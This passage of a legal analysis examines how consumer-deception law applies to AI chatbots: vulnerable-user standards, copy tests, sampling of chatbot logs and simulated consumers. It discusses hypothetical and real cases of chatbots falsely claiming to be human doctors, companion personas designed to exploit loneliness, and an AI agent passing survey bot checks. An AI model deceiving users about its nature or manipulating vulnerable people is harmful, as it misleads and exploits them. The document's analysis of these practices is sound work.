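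A trader who reaches a vulnerable group by accident can still break the law, but Article 5(3) requires only reasonable precautions, because some people will misunderstand even the most honest practice. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) interprets British law the same way in its guidance, *Unfair commercial practices* (2025). The test is objective, so it depends on whether the trader should have foreseen the effect, not whether it did. The CMA says traders are in a better position if they can produce evidence that they considered vulnerable groups.

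Section 247 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* keeps the foreseeability requirement, but the group no longer has to be clearly identifiable and the practice no longer has to affect that group alone. The section lists age, physical or mental health, credulity and "the circumstances they are in" as sources of vulnerability, and the words "among other things" show that the list is not exhaustive. Linklaters' *Consumer deep dive*, a law firm's guide to the Act, identifies circumstances as the new ground and leaves open whether it will make a practical difference. The CMA's examples of such circumstances are mourning, divorce and the loss of a job.

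| | US (Section 5) | EU (Article 5(3)) | UK (section 247) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The trader targets a group | The practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group | A group is particularly vulnerable to the practice |
| Characteristics listed | Children, the elderly, the terminally ill, as examples | Mental or physical infirmity, age, credulity | Age, health, credulity, circumstances, among others |
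| Must the trader have been able to foresee the vulnerability? | Not a separate requirement | Yes | Yes |

### How little courts have used it

Esposito and colleagues found that national courts in Europe seldom rely on Article 5(3). Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, call its practical role "extremely limited". They also point out that the adjustment changes only the viewpoint from which a court assesses a practice. Targeting vulnerable people is not unfair in itself, except for direct appeals to children to buy, and traders who target vulnerable people owe them no additional information or care.

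Some of the clearer examples come from Czech courts. In January 2014 the Supreme Administrative Court held that an authority judging advertisements aimed at sick people must take into account that they are less critical and more ready to believe in a cure. In 2015 it took a similar view of people arranging a relative's funeral, who usually lack information and are in a poor state to make decisions. In a 2014 case before Prague's Municipal Court, a trader had promised a consumer gifts for attending a sales presentation and never delivered them. The court thought that the promise alone could sway the consumer's decision, and that people who attend such events will largely believe even wildly unrealistic sales talk.

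In all of these cases, the product or event determined the audience. People shopping for cures are generally ill, and people hiring undertakers are nearly always bereaved. The judge could therefore adopt the group's viewpoint without data on who had been misled. This is much harder with a product that everyone uses.

### An app with a mixed audience

Suppose an app offers AI characters to talk to, and some of its users wrongly believe a human employee writes some of the replies. The app has 1,000,000 users, 90 per cent of them adults and 10 per cent teenagers.

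| Group | Users | Share misled | Number misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 900,000 | 5% | 45,000 |
| Teenagers | 100,000 | 40% | 40,000 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 8.5% | 85,000 |

The outcome depends on whether the court considers all users together or teenagers separately. Among all users, 8.5 per cent are misled. The FTC needs only a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers, but the company could respectably argue that 8.5 per cent falls short. Among teenagers, the figure is 40 per cent and that argument is hopeless.

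The overall figure is also easy to dilute. If the company attracts another 3,000,000 adults, of whom 5 per cent are again misled, the overall rate drops below 6 per cent, although just as many teenagers hold the false belief as before. A regulator can instead raise the rate by narrowing the group from teenagers to 13-year-olds, then to 13-year-olds who use the app alone at night, and so on until everybody in the group is misled. The group therefore has to be defined by something other than the mistake itself. Credulity comes closest to breaking this rule, and the *Unfair commercial practices* guidance deals with this by linking credulity to some independent feature. For instance, people who worry about the environment may be more susceptible to misleading green claims.

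Two points of European law complicate the example. First, Article 5(3) applies where the practice is likely to distort *only* the vulnerable group's behaviour, so the company could argue that the article does not apply because 45,000 adults were misled as well. That defence would be perverse, and the better reading is that the average adult must see through the practice, as 95 per cent of adults do here. Section 247 avoids the argument by omitting the word "only". Second, European judges ask about the average teenager, and 60 per cent of the teenagers were not misled. The test is not statistical, so a judge could still find that the typical teenager was likely to be misled, but the figure of 40 per cent would not settle the matter as it probably would in an American case.

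The percentages are invented, and a real case would need measured ones. A teenager may know that a chatbot is software and still think that its conversations are private, or that a doctor has checked its advice. A retired person may distrust everything a chatbot says about medicine and still mistake a chatbot's warm voice on the phone for a person's. Asking people only whether chatbots are human would miss some of these mistakes, so an authority has to ask each group about the specific claim in dispute.

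### Chatbots and the people who use them

The American trigger suits a general-purpose chatbot badly because the chatbot's maker addresses nearly everybody. Ideal Toy chose the times and programmes for its commercials so that children would see them. A company that offers cartoon characters or advertises inside children's games leaves similar evidence of targeting, but a company that offers a plain text box does not. The summary of the FTC's statement refers to a practice that "affects or is directed primarily to" a group, so an FTC lawyer could argue that a chatbot popular with teenagers affects them. The body of the statement, however, mentions only targeting, and teenagers who make up a tenth of the users are hard to describe as the primary audience.

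Foreseeability works better here, because the makers of a widely used chatbot can hardly say they did not expect teenagers, or people with dementia, to use it. A clause in the terms of service that restricts the product to adults would not help the company much under an objective test if its own figures showed that children ignored the clause. If Wongbandue had lived in Britain, section 247 would have fitted his case fairly well, because a company that offers a flirtatious character to the general public can foresee that some users will be ill and confused. An EU court would first have to decide whether the average user would have understood that Billie was not a real person.

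Some laws avoid these questions by requiring chatbots to remind minors that they are talking to software, whatever the minors believe. ECC-Net (2026), the network of European Consumer Centres that helps people with cross-border complaints, wants default protections in any service that minors are likely to use. It also wants companies to tell people clearly when they are dealing with an automated system and to give them an easy way to reach a human.

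#### What the provider learns from the conversation

A toy advertiser in 1961 chose a programme and guessed who was watching, but a chatbot's user may mention in the first minute that he is 13, or that his wife died in March. The company then has information about this particular person, so it seems odd to ask only what it could have foreseen about a group. For a similar situation, the FTC's notes to the 1983 statement cite a well-known summary of American tort law, under which a fact is material if the speaker knows that this listener, because of "his or her own peculiarities", will probably consider it important. Australian courts, as noted above, also take account of what a trader knew about an identified individual. The objective British test has the advantage of avoiding the open question of whether a company "knows" something that only its model has processed.

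Companies can also infer age or distress from a user's vocabulary, spelling and hours of use. Goanta argues in *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability* that such predictions are too unreliable to justify legal consequences for individuals. This is a good objection to inferences, but it does not apply when a user has stated his age. Liability for inferred vulnerability might also lead companies to stop making inferences. An objective test limits that risk, since a company cannot escape liability by refusing to look where a reasonable trader would have looked. However, the test may lead companies to monitor private conversations more closely, including those of adults who would prefer that they didn't.

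#### Grief, loneliness and delusion

Section 247 expressly covers people whose vulnerability may be temporary, such as a grieving user, through the word "circumstances". The position in the EU is disputed. The European Commission's 2021 guidance describes vulnerability as "dynamic and situational", as the law firm Wiggin (2022) reported, and treats the grounds in Article 5(3) as indicative. Ondrejová argues that the list is closed, because the UCPD fully harmonises national law and official guidance cannot add to the text. On this view, unemployment, financial distress and digital vulnerability are not grounds in their own right.

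Yet Ondrejová interprets the listed grounds broadly. Infirmity includes bereavement and pregnancy, and credulity can extend to the unemployed, owners of sick pets and people whose boiler has just broken down. On this reading, a closed list would exclude few people in practice. Loneliness may be one of the gaps. Ondrejová mentions it as a reason why older people believe alarming claims from sellers of burglar alarms, but a lonely 30-year-old who talks to a chatbot every evening fits neither age nor infirmity, and would be covered only if they counted as credulous. A person with delusions clearly has a mental infirmity, though the company may see no sign of it until well into the conversation.

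The hardest case is vulnerability that the product itself produces. Article 5(3) refers to characteristics that consumers already have, but Helberger and colleagues warn that chatbots and virtual assistants, which learn about their users to adapt to them, may trigger weaknesses or create new ones. The nearest precedent is addiction. Ondrejová counts gamblers and people dependent on alcohol or tobacco among the infirm, although the products they buy helped to make them so. A court could reason the same way about people who have become dependent on a companion chatbot.

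Long-term users of AI companions are not obviously easier to mislead than other users. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year has seen the AI label hundreds of times, and may be less likely than a newcomer to think the character is human but much more likely to believe that it loves them or that cancelling the subscription would hurt it. So a regulator would have to decide which false belief it was alleging before it chose the group. Some of these cases might fit better under the rules against undue influence, which focus more on pressure than on what the user believes.

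### Is everyone vulnerable online?

Helberger and colleagues would go further than any of these extensions. They argue that online sellers constantly observe and test how people respond, and can build "persuasion profiles", which estimate the kinds of influence that work best on a particular person. A seller can then approach anyone at a weak moment, including healthy, well-educated adults. On this account, vulnerability lies in the design of the market and the unequal relationship between seller and buyer, so the vulnerable consumer is no longer an exception. They draw on the legal theorist Martha Fineman, who holds that everyone is vulnerable because everyone has a body that can be harmed. They add that singling out weak groups stigmatises them.

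Goanta replies that "if anyone is vulnerable online, that means nobody is vulnerable". Children, people with addictions and people with few digital skills would still need protection as groups, and a universal or personalised concept could displace that protection. Traders would not know how to comply if the standard varied from person to person, and lower courts in different countries would apply it differently. Goanta also thinks that the focus on interfaces distracts from people who lie, such as influencers who conceal that they are paid, and suggests building on *Compass Banca* instead. Fineman partly anticipated the objection by conceding that people are vulnerable to different degrees.

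The figures for the app support Goanta's argument. If all 1,000,000 users count as vulnerable, the relevant share is again 8.5 per cent, and the average hides the 40 per cent figure for teenagers. A universal benchmark would therefore remove the adjustment's one strength, which is that it assesses a vulnerable group separately.

But Helberger and colleagues also conclude that using digital technology to *make* consumers vulnerable is itself an unfair practice, which does not depend on a universal benchmark. A court could reach this conclusion from what the trader did, without deciding which group the user belonged to. CERRE's recommendations leave some room for this approach, since they would treat fairness by design as part of the professional diligence the UCPD already requires, without creating a separate duty. A regulator could then ask why a company designed a companion character to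 tell lonely users that it misses them, and could condemn the design even if most of those users knew they were talking to software.

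## Measuring whether people are misled

The worked example of an app with a mixed audience used assumed figures for how many adults and teenagers held a false belief. In a real dispute, a regulator has to establish this, either by inferring it from the advertisement or by asking consumers. American law allows both methods, and the choice depends mainly on how plainly the advertisement makes the claim.

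### Reading a claim off the advertisement

In the early 1980s Kraft was losing sales of its individually wrapped cheese slices to cheaper imitations, so it ran advertisements telling parents that each slice had five ounces of milk, which would help give a little girl's bones the calcium they needed. Kraft did use five ounces of milk per slice, but about 30 per cent of the calcium was lost in processing, and most imitation slices contained about as much calcium as Kraft's. The FTC accused Kraft of falsely implying that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk and more than most imitations.

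The commissioners found both claims by watching the main commercial. They pointed to the word "has", the repeated quantity, the word "so" linking milk to calcium, and a picture of milk rising to a five-ounce mark in a glass. In a second commercial, about a class photograph, they found only the first claim, because nothing in it compared Kraft with an imitation. On appeal, Kraft argued that five commissioners cannot know what unstated messages shoppers perceive, and that reading the complaint first predisposes them to find whatever claim it alleges. Kraft wanted the FTC to produce outside evidence for every implied claim.

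In *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, held that the FTC may rely on its own reasoned analysis, without extrinsic evidence (evidence from outside the advertisement), as long as the claims are "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement". The court drew on *Thompson Medical* (1984), the FTC's decision against the maker of Aspercreme, a pain-relief cream that contained no aspirin. On this view, implied claims range from the obvious to the barely discernible. The commissioners look at the advertisement first, and if they cannot tell with confidence what it conveys, they turn to extrinsic evidence. The most convincing kind is a survey of what consumers thought after seeing the advertisement, though expert opinion and consumer testimony also count.

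The judges accepted much of Kraft's argument as a matter of policy. They saw a compelling case for making extrinsic evidence the norm rather than the exception, and they advised the FTC to adopt a consistent position on survey methods. Stolle (1995), in *The FTC's Reliance on Extrinsic Evidence in Cases of Deceptive Advertising*, proposed that the agency do this through an interpretive rule. Instead, the two sides still argue about survey methods in individual cases.

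*Telebrands* (2005) fell somewhere in the middle of the continuum. The company's advertisements for the Ab Force, an electronic belt, included little about what the belt did but reminded viewers of infomercials for similar belts. The commissioners concluded from the advertisements themselves that viewers would expect to lose weight and gain firm stomach muscles, and a copy test supported their conclusion.

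Reading the advertisement was not enough to decide whether ECM BioFilms, which sold an additive for plastics, had misled people. The company called the treated plastic "biodegradable", but the word alone does not show how quickly people expect a bottle to rot. Both sides commissioned surveys. The FTC's trial judge held that the agency had not proved an implied claim of complete decay within one year. According to a law firm's summary, Kelley Drye's *Administrative Law Judge Rejects FTC's Claim*, the agency's main evidence was a survey run through Google. The commissioners reversed the judge and found an implied claim of decay within five years, and the Sixth Circuit upheld that finding in *ECM BioFilms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2017).

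ECM had also argued that consumers who expect plastic to vanish in five years are not reasonable, because their idea of biodegradation is unscientific. The court replied that the standard is the public's impression, not scientific validity. This matters for AI products because many people hold beliefs about them that a computer scientist would reject. A user who wrongly assumes that a nurse checks a health chatbot's answers may still be a reasonable consumer.

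Competitors who sue over false advertising under the Lanham Act, the American trademark statute, face a stricter rule than the FTC. Courts generally require them to prove with outside evidence that an ad makes an implied claim, because judges lack the agency's experience. So the FTC might identify an implied claim just by looking at an AI-generated picture of a coat, while a rival shop suing over the same picture would probably have to pay for a survey.

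No survey is needed to interpret a chatbot's statement "I'm REAL." A persona called "Dr Mia" in a white coat makes a conspicuous implied claim to be a doctor, but it is harder to judge by looking how many viewers think she is a *human* doctor. Claims that companies may make about AI models in general are harder still to judge. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, wants the FTC to have copy tests or surveys for each company before it infers a promise of accuracy from marketing slogans. But in a note on the Alaskan craft goods case, the FTC wrote that it did not expect elaborate proof of consumer beliefs, only some evidence where inspecting the goods was not enough.

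### Inside a copy test

Suppose Dr Mia is a language model in a health app, and a regulator suspects people take the model for a licensed human doctor. A copy test can measure whether they do by showing some people the page, showing others an altered version, and comparing what the two groups understood.

The sample should consist of people who use such an app or might plausibly do so, and exclude anyone who works in advertising or for the company. If the regulator's theory concerns a vulnerable group, the sample needs enough members of that group to produce a separate result for them. The researcher then randomly assigns 600 people to two groups of 300.

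The first group sees the stimulus, which is the page as it would appear to a user on a phone, with its small print intact. Cropping out an "AI" label would bias the test against the company, while telling people to look for the label would bias it in the company's favor.

The second group sees a control, which is the same except for the feature suspected of misleading people. Here it might show the same layout and smiling face, but with the name "Mia, automated health guide" and no white coat. A control is needed because some people will say "licensed doctor" about any health app, from habit, inattention or guesswork. In the ECM case, Shane Frederick, a marketing professor who ran the FTC's survey, collected nearly 29,000 responses, each to one of 60 questions. Some people considered a plain plastic bottle and others one labelled "biodegradable". At least 44 to 49 per cent of those given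 the labelled bottle thought it would decompose completely within five years, compared with 13 per cent of those given the plain one.

The choice of control can decide the case. If the regulator objects to the whole persona, the control should drop both the title and the white coat. If the company persuades the court that the coat is harmless decoration, the control will keep it. More people in the control group will then think they are looking at a doctor, and the measured effect of the title will shrink.

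The researcher usually begins with open questions, such as "What, if anything, does this page tell you about who answers your questions?", because they don't suggest an answer. But people often leave out things they take for granted, so the researcher then asks closed questions, such as whether Dr Mia is a licensed human doctor, a human without a licence or a computer program, or whether the page doesn't say. The researcher varies the order of the options and includes "don't know". Offering too few options can discredit a survey, and the FTC criticised Kraft's consumer research for this.

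Finally, coders who do not know which group an answer came from sort the open answers into categories. The researcher needs a rule for ambiguous answers before seeing the results. For example, a respondent who says "she's a doctor" might mean that she plays one. ECM's expert, David Stewart, telephoned 400 people and asked how long something biodegradable takes to decay. Among those who gave a number and a unit of time, 64 per cent said five years or less. The figure was 23 per cent of all 400 respondents, which implies that only about 144 people gave a number and a unit. Both percentages are correct, but anyone quoting either one has to explain how the other roughly 256 people were counted.

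Suppose that 42 per cent of the 300 people who saw Dr Mia thought she was a licensed human, and 15 per cent of the control group thought the same about Mia. The calculation is a subtraction:

**net deception = test-group rate − control-group rate = 42% − 15% = 27%**

The title and coat led about 27 per cent of viewers to a false belief they would not otherwise have held. With 300 people in each group, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 20 to 34 per cent. With 50 in each group, the range would be about 10 to 44 per cent, wide enough for the two sides to dispute the result at trial.

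A copy test measures what people believe, not whether that belief is material, and survey answers about materiality can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Kraft's own surveys, 71 per cent of respondents rated calcium an extremely or very important reason for buying the slices, but only 1.7 per cent said they would stop buying them if they learned how much calcium processing removed. The FTC relied on the first figure and Kraft on the second. The Seventh Circuit sided with the FTC because it was rational to think that exaggerating the calcium would affect purchases. Dr Mia's owner would face a similar dispute, since nearly everyone will say that a medical adviser's qualifications matter, but far fewer may say they would delete a free app on learning that Mia is software.

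### How many people are enough

An endnote to the 1983 statement says that misleading a "significant minority" is enough, but gives no number. Court and Commission decisions provide some figures. In 1973 a federal appeals court considering Firestone's tyre advertisements was unwilling to overturn a finding of deception where 10 or 15 per cent of buyers were misled. In *Telebrands* the commissioners thought results between 10.5 and 17.3 per cent were enough to show that the advertisements conveyed the claims. In *ECM*, the word "biodegradable" added at least 31 percentage points for a bottle, 28 for a food container and 20 for a bag, and the Sixth Circuit held that even Stewart's 23 per cent would have supported the finding by itself.

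Lanham Act decisions fall in a similar range. In two disputes between antacid makers, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia regarded 7.5 per cent as too small a share in 1994 and accepted 15 per cent in 2002, in a case over the product name "Night Time Strength". Across the American cases, a party alleging deception is fairly safe with a figure above 20 per cent and likely to struggle with one in single digits, while figures in between are arguable. The numbers are hard to compare directly, because some are net of a control group and others are not (Stewart had no control). At 27 per cent net, the case against Dr Mia would be strong in the United States.

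European law gives less weight to such figures. *Gut Springenheide*, a dispute over six-grain eggs, lets a national judge order a survey in a difficult case but does not require one. The Court of Justice added that a judge who orders a survey must decide under national law what percentage of misled consumers would justify a ban. German courts had traditionally required only around 10 to 15 per cent. Because the average-consumer test is not statistical, a European regulator does not need a survey to win, and even a good survey may not be enough if the judge thinks a typical careful person would have seen through the persona.

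EU law sometimes requires measurement. Schebesta and Purnhagen point to the EU regulation on food information, under which a producer may present nutrition figures in a new form, such as a graphic, only with "scientifically valid evidence" that the average consumer understands it. The producer must show this in advance, whereas in a case about a misleading practice the authority carries the burden of proof. After *Compass Banca*, the authority can hardly rely on intuition to support a theory of cognitive bias, so copy tests may become more common in Europe, though no court has made them compulsory.

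### When every user sees something different

A copy test works because everyone sees the same advertisement. Dr Mia's welcome page is also the same for everyone, but in her conversations a language model writes a new reply each time, so a sentence that misleads one user may never appear to another.

Suppose that the app has 500,000 users with ten sessions each in a year, for a total of 5,000,000 sessions. The chatbot claims to be human in 2 per cent of these sessions, or 100,000, and 60 per cent of the people who receive that claim believe it. The chatbot has then misled people in 60,000 sessions, or 1.2 per cent of the total. Suppose also that in 200,000 sessions, including all 100,000 with the false claim, users had asked whether they were talking to a person.

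| Share of what? | Total | Share misled |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 5,000,000 | 1.2% |
| Users, if the misled sessions fall on them at random | 500,000 | About 11% |
| Sessions in which the user asked | 200,000 | 30% |
| Sessions in which the chatbot claimed to be human | 100,000 | 60% |

The likelihood that the false claim to be human misled people is 60 per cent, measured over the 100,000 sessions in which it appeared. The FTC used the same approach in its 1963 Danish pastry decision, which measured the misled segment against the people "to whom the representation is addressed". The company will prefer the first row, which counts all sessions and gives a rate far below anything an American court has accepted. It can argue that no system is perfect and that a newspaper would not be liable for a misprint in one copy out of eighty. But that rate is not comparable with those in advertising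 cases. When Firestone misled 15 per cent of buyers, the other 85 per cent had seen the claim and understood it correctly, whereas most of the 4,940,000 unaffected sessions here contained no claim to be human.

The law on salespeople is a closer analogy for AI outputs than the law on advertisements, because salespeople also say different things to different customers. In its notes, the FTC recommends consumer testimony particularly for oral representations. In *Peacock Buick*, a 1975 case about a car dealer, the commissioners relied on testimony that salespeople had "in some instances" led customers to ignore a warning in their contracts. European law goes further. According to Schebesta and Purnhagen, the Court of Justice held in a case against the Hungarian cable company UPC that giving wrong information to a single customer could be a misleading practice. On that reasoning, a chatbot's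 false claim to one user that it is a real doctor could be one too.

The 2 per cent still helps to estimate how many people need redress, set the size of a penalty, and decide whether a regulator with a small staff should take this case or another. The row for users serves the same purposes, and it also shows how a rate per session can make a product that people use every day look safer than it is. A user with ten sessions has about an 18 per cent chance of seeing the false claim at least once, if the claim appears at random. The row for questions asked is the best guide to the product's design, because it shows that the chatbot gives a false answer to half of the people who ask.

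#### Sampling conversations

To estimate these rates, an investigator has to measure separately how often the chatbot makes the claim and how people understand it. The company's logs are the obvious source for how often it makes the claim. A random sample of 1,000 sessions would contain about 20 false claims, and the true rate could then be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3.1 per cent, or 65,000 to 155,000 sessions. Even if the sample contained no false claims, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or 15,000 sessions.

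An investigator can find rare statements with less reading by searching where they are likely to occur, for example by reading 1,000 of the sessions in which users typed words like "real", "human" or "bot". The investigator also needs a sample of the remaining sessions, because users don't always use those words and a chatbot may claim without being asked that it went to medical school. Weighting each sample by the number of sessions it represents gives an overall rate. Reading private conversations with a health app is intrusive, so the investigator should work with extracts stripped of names where possible.

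For the second measurement, a copy test can use the logged conversations in place of an advertisement. Each participant in the test group reads one exchange drawn at random from those containing false claims, while a control group reads the same exchange with the false answer replaced by a truthful one. Because the sampling is random, the result describes the typical false claim rather than the most shocking one a lawyer could find. The method's weakness is that participants are reading someone else's conversation, so a person who has confided in Dr Mia for three months may read "I'm a real doctor" very differently from a survey participant.

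#### Simulated users and tolerances

Logs exist only after launch, and the company holds them. An outside tester can instead write software that simulates users, sends the chatbot the same opening many times, and counts the replies. This can also cover situations that are rare in the logs, such as a confused elderly man asking for the fifth time whether the person he is writing to is real. But the results depend on the script. A chatbot that lies in half of the simulated sessions in which someone asks whether it is a person may lie in 2 per cent of real sessions or in 20, depending on how often real users ask. Simulated users can therefore supply the rates in the lower rows of the table, but the upper rows require logs. The tester should also record the model's version and the test date, since the company may change the model.

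Neither American nor European consumer law sets a permissible rate of false statements by a chatbot. A regulator setting one would first have to choose which sessions to count. For a service with 5 million sessions, a tolerance of 0.1 per cent permits 5,000 false claims if it applies to all of them, but 200 if it applies only to the 200,000 in which users asked whether they were talking to a human. The second is preferable. It is also easy to check, since about 3,000 simulated questions without a false answer would give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent for questions of that kind. No finite test can confirm a rate of zero. The limit should be tightest where the company can most easily prevent the falsehood, as it can when a user directly asks whether they are talking to a human. Coders will disagree about what counts as a failure in vaguer matters, such as a tone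 that suggests medical experience.

### Simulated consumers

Language models can simulate users. A more ambitious proposal is to use them in place of consumers in the copy test itself, to estimate what a reasonable person would have understood. Arbel (2025) tested this idea in *The Generative Reasonable Person* by repeating three studies of ordinary people's legal judgments with models instead of people, collecting nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Chat, Grok-4-Fast, Kimi K2, Mistral Medium and Qwen 3 Max. The first study used seven of them, and the other two used all eight.

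A model asked directly what the reasonable person thinks might repeat a textbook answer or guess what the questioner wants to hear. To address this, Arbel opened a fresh session for each answer, so that the model could not remember earlier ones, and randomly varied one detail of the story across sessions. Many sessions also gave the model a persona, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner with a high-school education. The main test in the first two studies was whether changing the detail shifted the models' answers in the same direction as it had shifted people's.

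The first study concerned carelessness. In the original, by the law professor Christopher Jaeger, people judged someone who had skipped a precaution before an accident. They were much harsher if 90 per cent of others took the precaution than if 10 per cent did, a difference of 4.98 points on a 21-point scale. Whether the precaution was worth its cost made a difference of only 1.1 points, which could have been due to chance. The models also gave more weight to common practice than to cost, although legal textbooks emphasise cost. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro did the opposite. But the models' differences were larger, at 9.71 points for common practice and 4.41 for cost, about twice and four times the human differences.

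Arbel next repeated Roseanna Sommers's study of consent, in which a shopper buys something only to collect reward points. The clerk lies either about what the product is or about whether it earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the shopper, yet they also thought the shopper had consented more fully in that case. Seven of the eight models reproduced each half of this odd pattern. The models saw much less consent than people did. On a seven-point scale, they averaged 2.42 for the lie about points and 2.08 for the lie about the product, compared with 4.72 and 3.68 for people.

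The third study, by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, is the closest to consumer law. In its scenario, a seller promises that there is no fee, but the fine print imposes a charge of $2.99 per payment. All eight models, like laypeople, rated a court as quite likely to enforce the charge, the customer as having consented to it only somewhat, and the charge as unfair. Five of the eight gave scores closer to those of laypeople than of legally trained respondents, but with so few models, that split could easily arise by chance.

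Arbel wants judges and regulators to use simulated consumers only alongside human judgment. Anyone relying on them should disclose the model, prompts and personas so that the other side can try alternatives, and should check the results against real surveys when the stakes are high. Arbel also warns that the models are biased towards majority views, are less reliable for narrower groups, and reflect the social attitudes of the time when their training data was written. A regulator could still use simulated consumers to pilot a test of a juice label, showing some only the front of the package and others the ingredients as well.

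Arbel says the models are better at identifying what tends to matter to people than how much it matters. This is the most important limit for deception cases, because net deception measures the size of an effect. Suppose a label misleads 8 per cent of consumers, net of the control, and a simulation doubles the effect, as Arbel's first study did. The regulator would see 16 per cent, and a weak case would look like one the FTC has won. Subtracting the control does not correct this, because it removes errors that affect both groups equally but not errors that inflate the difference between them.

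Social scientists have raised related objections. Bisbee and colleagues, whom Arbel cites, found in 2024 that simulated survey answers can match the public's average opinion while misrepresenting how opinions spread around it, and that the answers vary with the wording of the prompt. The spread matters because a copy test measures how large a minority holds a particular belief. Later in 2025, Peng, Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins", models each given one real person's answers to an extensive survey, and compared them with those people in 19 further studies. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's.

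Simulating consumers is especially difficult for AI personas, because a regulator who wants to know whether people mistake Dr Mia for a human would be asking a language model, trained on a great deal of writing about chatbots, to imagine not recognising one. Simulations are also weakest for narrow groups, so they are least trustworthy for the thirteen-year-olds and stroke patients whose viewpoint courts must sometimes adopt. Arbel regards consumer protection as the most promising field for simulated consumers, arguing that its legal question is itself empirical. That overstates the case, because judges also use the standard to prescribe how careful people should be.

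For now, simulation is best suited to early internal testing. A company could try twenty versions of a welcome screen on simulated users, discard those that seem to confuse them, and test the remaining two or three on people. But online testing with people has also become less reliable. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI agent could complete online surveys while passing nearly all of the standard checks for inattentive or automated respondents. A researcher who recruits an online panel to find out whether people take Dr Mia for a human therefore has to verify that the respondents are human. This makes evidence from people more expensive at a time when simulated evidence is becoming cheap.

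## AI answers as claims made to consumers

A copy test measures how people understand a claim, so somebody has to identify the claim first. Kraft's sentences about milk all came from its advertisers. A chatbot's maker also writes advertisements, but the chatbot generates sentences that no employee has read, and its design may lead users to assume things that neither the advertisements nor the replies state. Deception law applies most clearly to the advertisements, fairly well to some of the replies and, so far, poorly to the assumptions.

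### Advertising the system

Workado, an American company, sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98 per cent accurate. The company told customers that it had developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. In a complaint announced in April 2025, the FTC alleged that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing, and that it was right about 53 per cent of the time on other text. An editor using the tool to check 200 freelance articles, half of them AI-written, would get about four wrong at 98 per cent accuracy and about 94 wrong at 53 per cent, compared with about 100 by tossing a coin.

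Under the FTC's substantiation doctrine, a seller who makes an objective claim also implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim. A seller without adequate evidence therefore deceives customers even if the claim later turns out to be true, so the FTC did not need to prove the 53 per cent figure to win. Workado settled, and the final order of August 2025 forbids it to advertise the accuracy of such tools without competent and reliable evidence.

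DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, nobody at the company had tested whether the product's work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay settled, agreeing to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the limits of the service. The FTC has also challenged claims about facial recognition software and scanners that were supposed to detect weapons.

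These cases are uncontroversial. A number or a comparison with a lawyer is an express claim that can be tested, and the company chose the words. Even opponents of the FTC's newer ideas about AI approve of these cases. Sayyed, a former head of the agency's policy planning office, thinks the traditional analysis applies to such claims "without modification".

### Answers from the system

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. The site's chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket first and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, applied for the reduction and was refused.

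In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt, a customer, should have followed the link in the chatbot's answer, because customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more reliable than another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

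Moffatt v. Air Canada was the first well-known ruling on a chatbot's false answer, although the tribunal's decisions do not bind courts. The chatbot predated the release of ChatGPT and probably did not use a language model. The tribunal decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness and a loss, whereas Section 5 requires neither. The facts would still fit a deception case easily, because Air Canada knew its own fare rules, a customer asked about them, and the false answer affected a purchase.

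The FTC takes a similar view of AI agents, which carry out tasks for a company as well as answering questions. According to Zweifel-Keegan's October 2026 commentary, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, the agency's position extends consumer protection liability to the actions of autonomous agents.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT produced an account in which Walters, who had no part in the case, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the document, OpenAI warned users generally about errors, and Riehl found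 out within about an hour and a half that the story was false. The court also found that OpenAI was not at fault and that Walters had suffered no damage, so he would have lost even without the disclaimers.

The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they look because both the companies' roles and the readers differed. Air Canada was answering questions about its own terms and wanted customers to act on the answers, whereas OpenAI had no connection with the lawsuit that Riehl asked about. Riehl was a journalist with access to the real complaint, and defamation depends on how the recipient understood the statement. A regulator applying the reasonable-consumer test would consider ordinary users, many of whom have no document to compare with the answer. *Walters* therefore helps OpenAI only modestly in a consumer case.

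Courts elsewhere may be stricter. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI over a false statement on its chatbot Grok's X account that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. The court attributed the statement to xAI.

### The implied promise of a best effort

Each of these disputes involved a specific false sentence that someone could point to. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) goes further and treats the way companies present AI systems in general as a promise. President Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The two sitting commissioners approved the proposal on 1 July 2026, and the public had until 31 July to comment. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final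 version by early December.

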